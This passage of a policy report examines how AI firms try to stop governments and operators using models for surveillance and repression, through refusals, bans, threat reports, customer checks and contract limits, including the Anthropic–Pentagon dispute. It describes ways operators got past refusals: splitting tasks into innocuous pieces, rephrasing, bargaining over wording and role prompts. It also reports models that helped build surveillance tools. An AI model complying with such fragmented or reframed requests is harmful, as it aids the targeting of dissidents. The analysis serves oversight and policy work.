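Operators can also get around checks by using many accounts or someone else's. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a trade in anonymous access to AI models, in which software registers accounts automatically and moves from one free trial to the next. The man who ran the fake-news operation in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. OpenAI now requires services to get its approval before reselling direct access to its models, and Anthropic forbids unauthorised reselling, but neither rule will deter resellers who already operate in secret.

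### What models refuse

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and some run separate filters that block an answer before the user sees it. In the case of the Iranian operator who built malware to spy on people inside Iran, Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were plainly malicious. Claude did worse when the operator split the work into small pieces over later sessions, because a piece such as a fake login page looks much like ordinary web design. Anthropic does not say how often those smaller requests succeeded, so the refusal rate makes the safeguards look more effective than they were.

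The same weakness helped the two Iranian security units. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but complied with many requests to build surveillance software. One unit got a tool for identifying users of messaging apps and a Firefox extension that posed as a prayer-time guide while collecting people's social media identities. The other unit used Claude in an analysis of 155,216 tweets that picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

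In Malaysia, Claude recognised that one of the fabricated dossiers was political defamation, but the operator negotiated milder wording and carried on. Claude refused requests for covert interrogation and large numbers of fake personas from the operator who gathered information on Uyghur fighters in Syria. But it wrote his messages in the Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in, so he could work without speaking Arabic. A security service could recruit informers among exiles in the same way.

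Some safeguards failed even when users didn't disguise their purpose. One Chinese operator told Claude to act as a "senior emergency public opinion analyst" serving the Chinese government, and Claude produced briefings that listed dissidents as threats to stability. Among the three linked Chinese cases, the police academy student got past a refusal by rephrasing, and another account worked through many sessions without intervention. Even a filter that checked only for an openly stated purpose should have caught some of these requests.

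No outside researcher appears to have published a test of how often models refuse repressive requests. Liu and colleagues instead measured how often models refuse to help citizens organise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested safeguards in general. According to OpenAI's newsletter, the institute's researchers built an automated search for repeatable ways around a model's safeguards, and OpenAI then changed its systems to make such attacks harder.

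A useful test of whether models refuse repressive requests would have to include the small, innocent-looking tasks that Claude failed to catch. It would also need to count refusals of legitimate work. Human rights groups that document arrests collect names, dates and posts, as police do, so without that count a model could get a perfect score by refusing both.

### The refusals in OpenAI's two cases

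OpenAI's February and June 2026 reports show how refusals work alongside the other controls. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, which kept OpenAI's model out of the planning. But there is no sign that the refusal delayed the campaign. It had already gone ahead when the same user returned about two weeks later with a status report to polish.

The status reports the user brought back after the refusal did far more damage to the operation than the refusal itself. The refused plan showed only what the user wanted to do, while the reports gave OpenAI's investigators a rare hashtag, named targets, and methods, some of which they could match to public posts. If OpenAI had closed the account on the day of the refusal, it would probably never have seen the hashtag.

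That seems to be an argument for leaving suspicious accounts open, but OpenAI does not say when it banned the account or whether it was already watching it. A company that waits also keeps helping the operation. Editing a status report probably did little harm, since the harassment it described had already happened. Waiting would be much harder to justify if the user were asking the model to find a dissident's home address.

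In the June case, ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Teacher Li for the firm with provincial government clients, though it helped with routine work such as extracting usernames. It did write comments for the second group in OpenAI's report, and some of them harassed dissidents. OpenAI does not explain why ChatGPT refused the firm's request but not the second group's. The short, colloquial comments may have looked less like abuse than a direct request to insult a named man did.

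When the second group asked for a system to monitor people under special watch, ChatGPT gave general advice on storing the data but no method of collecting it. If the model was going to answer at all, withholding collection methods was sensible, since advice on storage is easy to find elsewhere and collection turns a database into surveillance. However, the group had already described the purpose in its request, so a full refusal would have been easier to defend.

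All three requests show why a company cannot rely on refusals alone. The model mostly evaluates the current request, and a request to put usernames in a spreadsheet is harmless by itself. An investigator who looks at the whole account can see what the usernames are for.

### Finding and banning accounts

Companies say little about how they find these accounts, since the details would help people avoid detection. The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* mentions a combination of automated systems and human review. Anthropic can respond to a suspected breach with a warning, slower service, a suspension or a permanent ban.

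Many of the clues came from what users asked the AI to do. For example, a Chinese state security bureau had Claude write a manual on using AI for intelligence work. Companies also share tips. OpenAI told Anthropic that a user it had previously removed had returned to OpenAI's service, which led Anthropic to the Kenyan account that was mass-producing political tweets.

A ban's effect depends on whether the operation still needs the model. Banning the operator tied to the surveillance vendor S2T interrupted the profiling itself while the platform was still a pilot. In Mali, where Claude had only helped write the software, the ban stopped further design work but not the platform.

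OpenAI's Sasha Baker argues that democracies need to make digital repression harder. Bans do this to a small extent. An operator who loses an account has to find another or set up an open-weight model, which takes equipment and some skill, and Anthropic's threat intelligence chief has seen operators make that move. The effect is limited because the work is not very demanding. Axios points out that none of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models, so the operators could probably manage with a free replacement.

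Companies can also ban the wrong people. An exile who asks a model to sort hundreds of threats against her by author may look much like someone compiling a file on opponents. OpenAI lets users appeal, but this helps only if the exile is willing to explain who she is and the reviewer can distinguish her from someone compiling such a file.

### Threat reports

A public report can have wider effects than an account ban, because other platforms can learn from it what to look for and governments can cite it. It can also name companies, as Anthropic did with S2T and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri. Naming a company would not be enough to justify sanctions, but it gives officials a starting point.

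The reports help governments more than victims. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, but it does not say whether it tried to warn the ten private citizens whom Claude had named for "control", whereas WhatsApp warned the people targeted with Paragon's spyware. Warning someone in China could also alert the police, so not warning them may have been safer, but Anthropic could explain how it decides whether to warn people.

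The companies also report on different things. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report concentrates on hacking and influence operations. It says that people from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia used Google's AI to make political satire and other material, including posters, though Google had not found this material in circulation. In one case somebody tried to identify the exact make and model of a "high-value" target's computer and asked for photographs of the person using it. Google does not say who the target was, so readers cannot tell whether it was a company director or a journalist.

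Anthropic and OpenAI also use evidence from Microsoft and Meta. Anthropic cites a July 2026 Microsoft report on an attack through hotel Wi-Fi that matched what Anthropic had seen a Russian espionage group do. The match shows that two companies can confirm each other's findings, although the main targets were Ukrainian and European officials, not Russian dissidents. Meta sees the accounts on its social networks, and OpenAI still uses Meta's 2023 attribution when it connects new activity to Spamouflage.

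Nobody outside the companies audits their threat reports, so a company can leave out a case that would embarrass it or offend a customer without readers knowing. OpenAI's June report shows how a company's interests can shape what it emphasizes. The report's title and introduction were about Chinese attempts to influence American debates on AI, including false claims about ChatGPT's security, while the harassment of exiles was a secondary theme. Governments may have some influence too, since Anthropic promised in June to share its threat reports with the US government before publishing them.

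Operators also learn from published reports to be more careful. A police officer who has read OpenAI's February report knows not to paste internal updates into an American chatbot, and his colleagues reportedly already have local models. If the careless users leave first, the companies will detect fewer cases even if repression grows, so a fall in reported cases would be a poor measure of success.

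Companies could address some of these problems fairly easily by publishing how many accounts they banned for state surveillance or harassment, how long each had been active, and how many of the operators came back. An outside reviewer bound by confidentiality could check a sample against the logs. WhatsApp's failed contempt motion against NSO shows how hard it is to keep detection methods secret while asking others to trust the conclusion, but a reviewer could see the methods without publishing them.

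### Checks on customers

Campaigners and researchers who study spyware have long wanted to know who really owns the companies in the trade. The Atlantic Council proposes extending this idea to AI through "Know Your Vendor", which would require companies that resell AI models and businesses that buy them to disclose their real owners. The proposal is aimed at hacking and at Chinese companies that copy American models, so it would need some adjustment to address repression.

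Spyware firms have few customers to check, while AI companies have millions, most of whom want help with homework or emails. OpenAI has tried prior approval on a smaller scale. Until late 2022 it required developers to register their applications, and for a time developers also had to wait for approval. According to the change log in its usage policies, it then switched to monitoring what customers did. The new approval rules for resellers and for police and intelligence work bring back a small part of the old system.

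Ownership checks would help most against firms. S2T, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri and the Chinese firm with provincial government clients were all businesses, and an AI company that asked about their owners and clients could have turned some of them away or caught them lying. The checks would do little about a lone consultant or a police academy student with a personal subscription, and they would not stop a state agency willing to set up a front company.

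Identity checks could put dissidents at high risk. An activist who writes under a pseudonym would have to give a company her passport and a scan of her face. A hacker, a dishonest employee or a court order could then link her name to everything she had drafted, including testimony from people still in the country. The Canadian Spamouflage campaign published one critic's passport number, so such operators already look for this kind of information. An exile whose government has refused to renew her passport might fail the check.

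Checks should therefore become stricter as the use becomes more dangerous. A customer who wants to process hundreds of thousands of posts automatically, or resell access, could reasonably have to name its owners and clients, while somebody who uses a chatbot to translate a speech should not have to. A human rights group with a large archive would fall under the stricter rule, but it could register as an organisation without naming its sources.

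The Atlantic Council's focus on resellers and business customers fits that approach. Anthropic's selfie checks do not, because the policy covers consumer accounts but not commercial plans. Businesses may face other checks. Under the policy as written, though, Anthropic can require a face scan from an exile with a personal subscription but not from a surveillance firm on a commercial plan.

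## Contract limits when the customer is a government

When an army or police force buys a surveillance tool or a language model under its own name, the seller knows who its customer is and has usually negotiated terms with it. Those terms, along with the general law, determine what the customer may do with the product. The people the terms protect have little say in them, because a critic of the government is not a party to the contract and may never learn that it exists.

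### NSO's customer policy

The spyware trade has the longest record of such promises. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report*, the company's first, describes Pegasus customers as vetted state agencies that may aim it only at "legitimate criminal or terror group targets". NSO Group says its contracts limit customers to preventing and investigating serious crimes, including terrorism, and require them to ensure that nobody uses the product to violate human rights. Israel must also license the exports. Axios' *Controversial spyware firm claims new human rights safeguards* (2019) reports that when the company published a human rights policy in September 2019, a spokesperson said it had already ended three contracts over violations.

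Those terminations show that a seller can cut off a government, but also that NSO's vetting had let in at least three customers that went on to break the rules. Axios reported that Mexico had used Pegasus on people who supported a tax on soft drinks. Amnesty International's *Israeli spyware firm NSO must match words with action* (2019) said the policy came too late for scores of activists targeted by governments, including Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati sentenced to ten years in prison in 2018. The policy did not end the abuse; researchers were still finding Pegasus on the phones of Serbian government critics in October 2026.

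The contracts failed partly because the customer's own law defines "serious crime". A government that jails people for criticising it can call its critics criminals and consider itself within the terms. The human rights clause ought to prevent this, but it leaves the customer to judge its own conduct. NSO says it cannot see what its customers collect. If so, it depends on journalists and forensic researchers to learn of breaches, usually after the harm has happened.

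Outsiders could not check how NSO applied its rules. In May 2021 Amnesty International (2021) could not tell whether promised audits had begun or whether an independent auditor would carry them out. Disclosure has since become worse. *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reported that NSO's latest transparency report, unlike earlier ones, did not give the number of customers the company had rejected, investigated, suspended or cut off. Amnesty International's *NSO Group's new transparency report is "another missed opportunity"* criticized an earlier edition for ignoring compensation and other remedies for victims, for whom even strict contract enforcement may do nothing.

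### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's cloud service Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls (Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025). The archive held millions of everyday calls from Gaza and the West Bank. The military made the recordings with its own resources, kept them in a closed-off part of Azure and analysed the audio with AI, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report*. The recordings covered civilians in general, so this is not strictly a case about dissent, but such an archive would work just as well for finding critics.

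Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would review the allegations, with technical help from an independent consultancy. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president told staff on 25 September that Microsoft does not open customers' content in such investigations (Smith, 2025). This limited the reviewers to Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

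Those records supported parts of the story, showing that the defence ministry was using AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled specified subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, but kept its other work for Israel, such as cybersecurity. The case belongs on the top step of the attribution scale because a government body ran the archive, though this is based on press reporting that Microsoft has only partly confirmed.

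Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. The company had a clear rule and the technical means to enforce it, but it learned of the problem from a newspaper. It also faced pressure from its staff, and The New Arab reported that a dozen employees had lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests over the company's role in the war in Gaza.

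The decision came seven weeks after the first article. Unit 8200 seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of that article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to extracts from The Guardian's later report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper. The unit lost some services and had to move a very large archive, but nothing suggests that it had to delete any calls.

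### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, concerned what the department might do in future and did not begin with a documented abuse. Most of the facts come from Judge Rita Lin's 2026 ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, in the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The rules for this work were looser than Anthropic's general usage policy. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without human control.

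In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

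The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The department's 2012 instructions had described the danger such a label is meant to address as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

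### Who should set the limits

The government's first argument is about accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the surveillance laws and judges apply them, so a vendor that forbids a lawful use is making public policy without answering to the public. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military.

Officials also objected that an officer in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a vendor to answer the phone, and cannot know what its next management will allow. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time to ask for any exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that backed the government in court, accepts that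 a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of something the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses of it.

According to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

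Anthropic's Amodei said both uses he wanted to bar were technically legal, Deseret News (2026) reported, so a contract allowing every lawful use would allow them too. In his emails to Michael, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. A rule that lets an officer read strangers' public posts does limited harm when an agency has staff to read only a few thousand people's posts, but much more when a model can read everyone's.

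Anthropic also raised a practical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. It said it objected to only one or two per cent of possible uses, according to PPC Land. Amodei wrote in his February statement that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. That offer weakens the complaint about a veto, since the department could change suppliers if it rejected the restrictions. The same restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance.

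Anthropic rejected the department's last compromise because its "legalese" would let officials disregard the safeguards at will, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Court-released emails confirm that the two sides were arguing about guardrails, not about whether the Pentagon could use Claude at all (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*).

The accountability argument is strong, and would be stronger against a vendor whose rules were worse than the law. It is weakest on dissent, because the officials who would conduct the surveillance also make the first decision, often in secret, about whether it is lawful. A judge found that American officials had treated campus protests about Palestine as support for Hamas, but his ruling came months after the State Department had begun revoking students' visas. A contract limit can apply during those months, but it is a poor substitute for a statute because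 the company can drop it in the next negotiation. European law offers little help here because the EU AI Act excludes defence, according to Constantin (2026) in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

### Two courts, two rulings

The department had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin blocked the measures later that month, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it publicly, and had not given the company a chance to respond first. The entire official justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after two of the three measures. He wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, Michael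 emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

The government won the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on 25 September. Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the department's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain. The law they applied covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", while the law in the case before Lin requires "an adversary". They noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute over an overseas military operation had left the department unsure whether the model would perform. On free speech, they held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had called the decision "a spectacular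 overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The courts also described the product differently. Lin called the usage limit "purely contractual", because Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts or alter a model once the department has installed it. She traced one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the ban on mass surveillance existed only in the contract, but Claude's training can make it refuse some requests wherever it runs.

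The rulings deal with different measures, so one does not cancel the other. The department may keep Anthropic out of its own supply chain, but Lin ruled against the wider ban on contractors and the order to other agencies. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. The full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

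A win would not restore the limit. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, and Constantin reported that by September the department had already moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described plans to move the rest within weeks.

### What other suppliers accepted

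At the February meeting Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised the same concerns. His January order implies that a company signing a new AI contract with the department has to accept the "any lawful use" clause. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. His criticism deserves some skepticism because he was writing about a competitor that had just won business from his customer.

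A contract clause covers the purpose of a whole task, even if the user splits it into several requests, whereas a safety layer, if it works like other filters, judges each request separately. If the contract permits every lawful use, the supplier has no contractual ground to object to lawful surveillance that its filter missed.

The companies are closer to one another than the dispute suggests. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) used records that The Intercept sued to obtain and found that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all had close relationships with the military. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

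### What makes a contract limit enforceable

A contract limit on a government customer works only if both sides would apply its definition in the same way, there is a way to detect a breach, and the supplier can stop the service. The limit is also less effective if a rival will supply the same service without it.

| | NSO's customers | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Anthropic and the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
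| Definition | "Serious crimes", under the customer's law | Mass surveillance of civilians | Mass surveillance of Americans |
| Sight of use | None, by NSO's account | Its own business records | None once installed |
| Power to stop | Yes; three contracts ended by 2019 | Yes, and used | None over an installed model |
| Rival supplier | Other spyware makers | Amazon, reportedly | OpenAI and others |

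Small differences in wording can decide who is protected. Amodei's statement referred to "mass domestic surveillance", which would include surveillance of foreign students in the United States. The restriction that Lin described protects "Americans", which may leave them out. Neither phrase defines how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass". A better clause might forbid sorting people by political opinion, and forbid compiling files on people in the country unless a court has approved each name. A supplier could apply that test without settling what is lawful. However, it could not check a secret operation against the contract if it was not allowed to know that the operation existed.

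Microsoft's case suggests that a supplier can learn the scale of a customer's use from storage bills, without reading the customer's data. The number of documents an agency sends to a model would also show scale. The supplier may not have even this information if the model runs on a classified network or on the customer's own machines. The Pentagon's version of Claude gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. An inspector with a security clearance could read them and report a breach of contract without exposing the operation.

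Microsoft could disable the Israeli unit's subscriptions because the service ran in the company's own data centres. When a model is installed on a government network, its maker can only withhold the next version. The installed version does not change by itself and keeps working, much as the Malian surveillance platform did after Anthropic banned its designer. An installed copy also keeps its training, including any tendency to refuse. This training is the only safeguard that local use does not remove, and the D.C. Circuit counted it as a reason to exclude the supplier.

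A supplier's right to stop is also weaker when the customer regulates the supplier. The government that threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February restricted the company's newest models through export law in June. Few companies could expect to withstand such pressure as well as a leading AI developer, and a smaller supplier might well give in before the dispute became public.

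Competition is the hardest problem to solve by contract. A supplier that refuses can cause delay and expense, but moving from Anthropic took the Pentagon only months, and a government that uses an open-weight model needs no supplier's consent. Rules that bind the buyer avoid part of this problem. Executive Order 14093 restricts federal use of risky spyware regardless of who sells it, and a similar rule on AI surveillance would give less scrupulous vendors no advantage. It would also meet the Pentagon's main objection because elected officials would write it, but the agencies it restrained would have to apply it to themselves.
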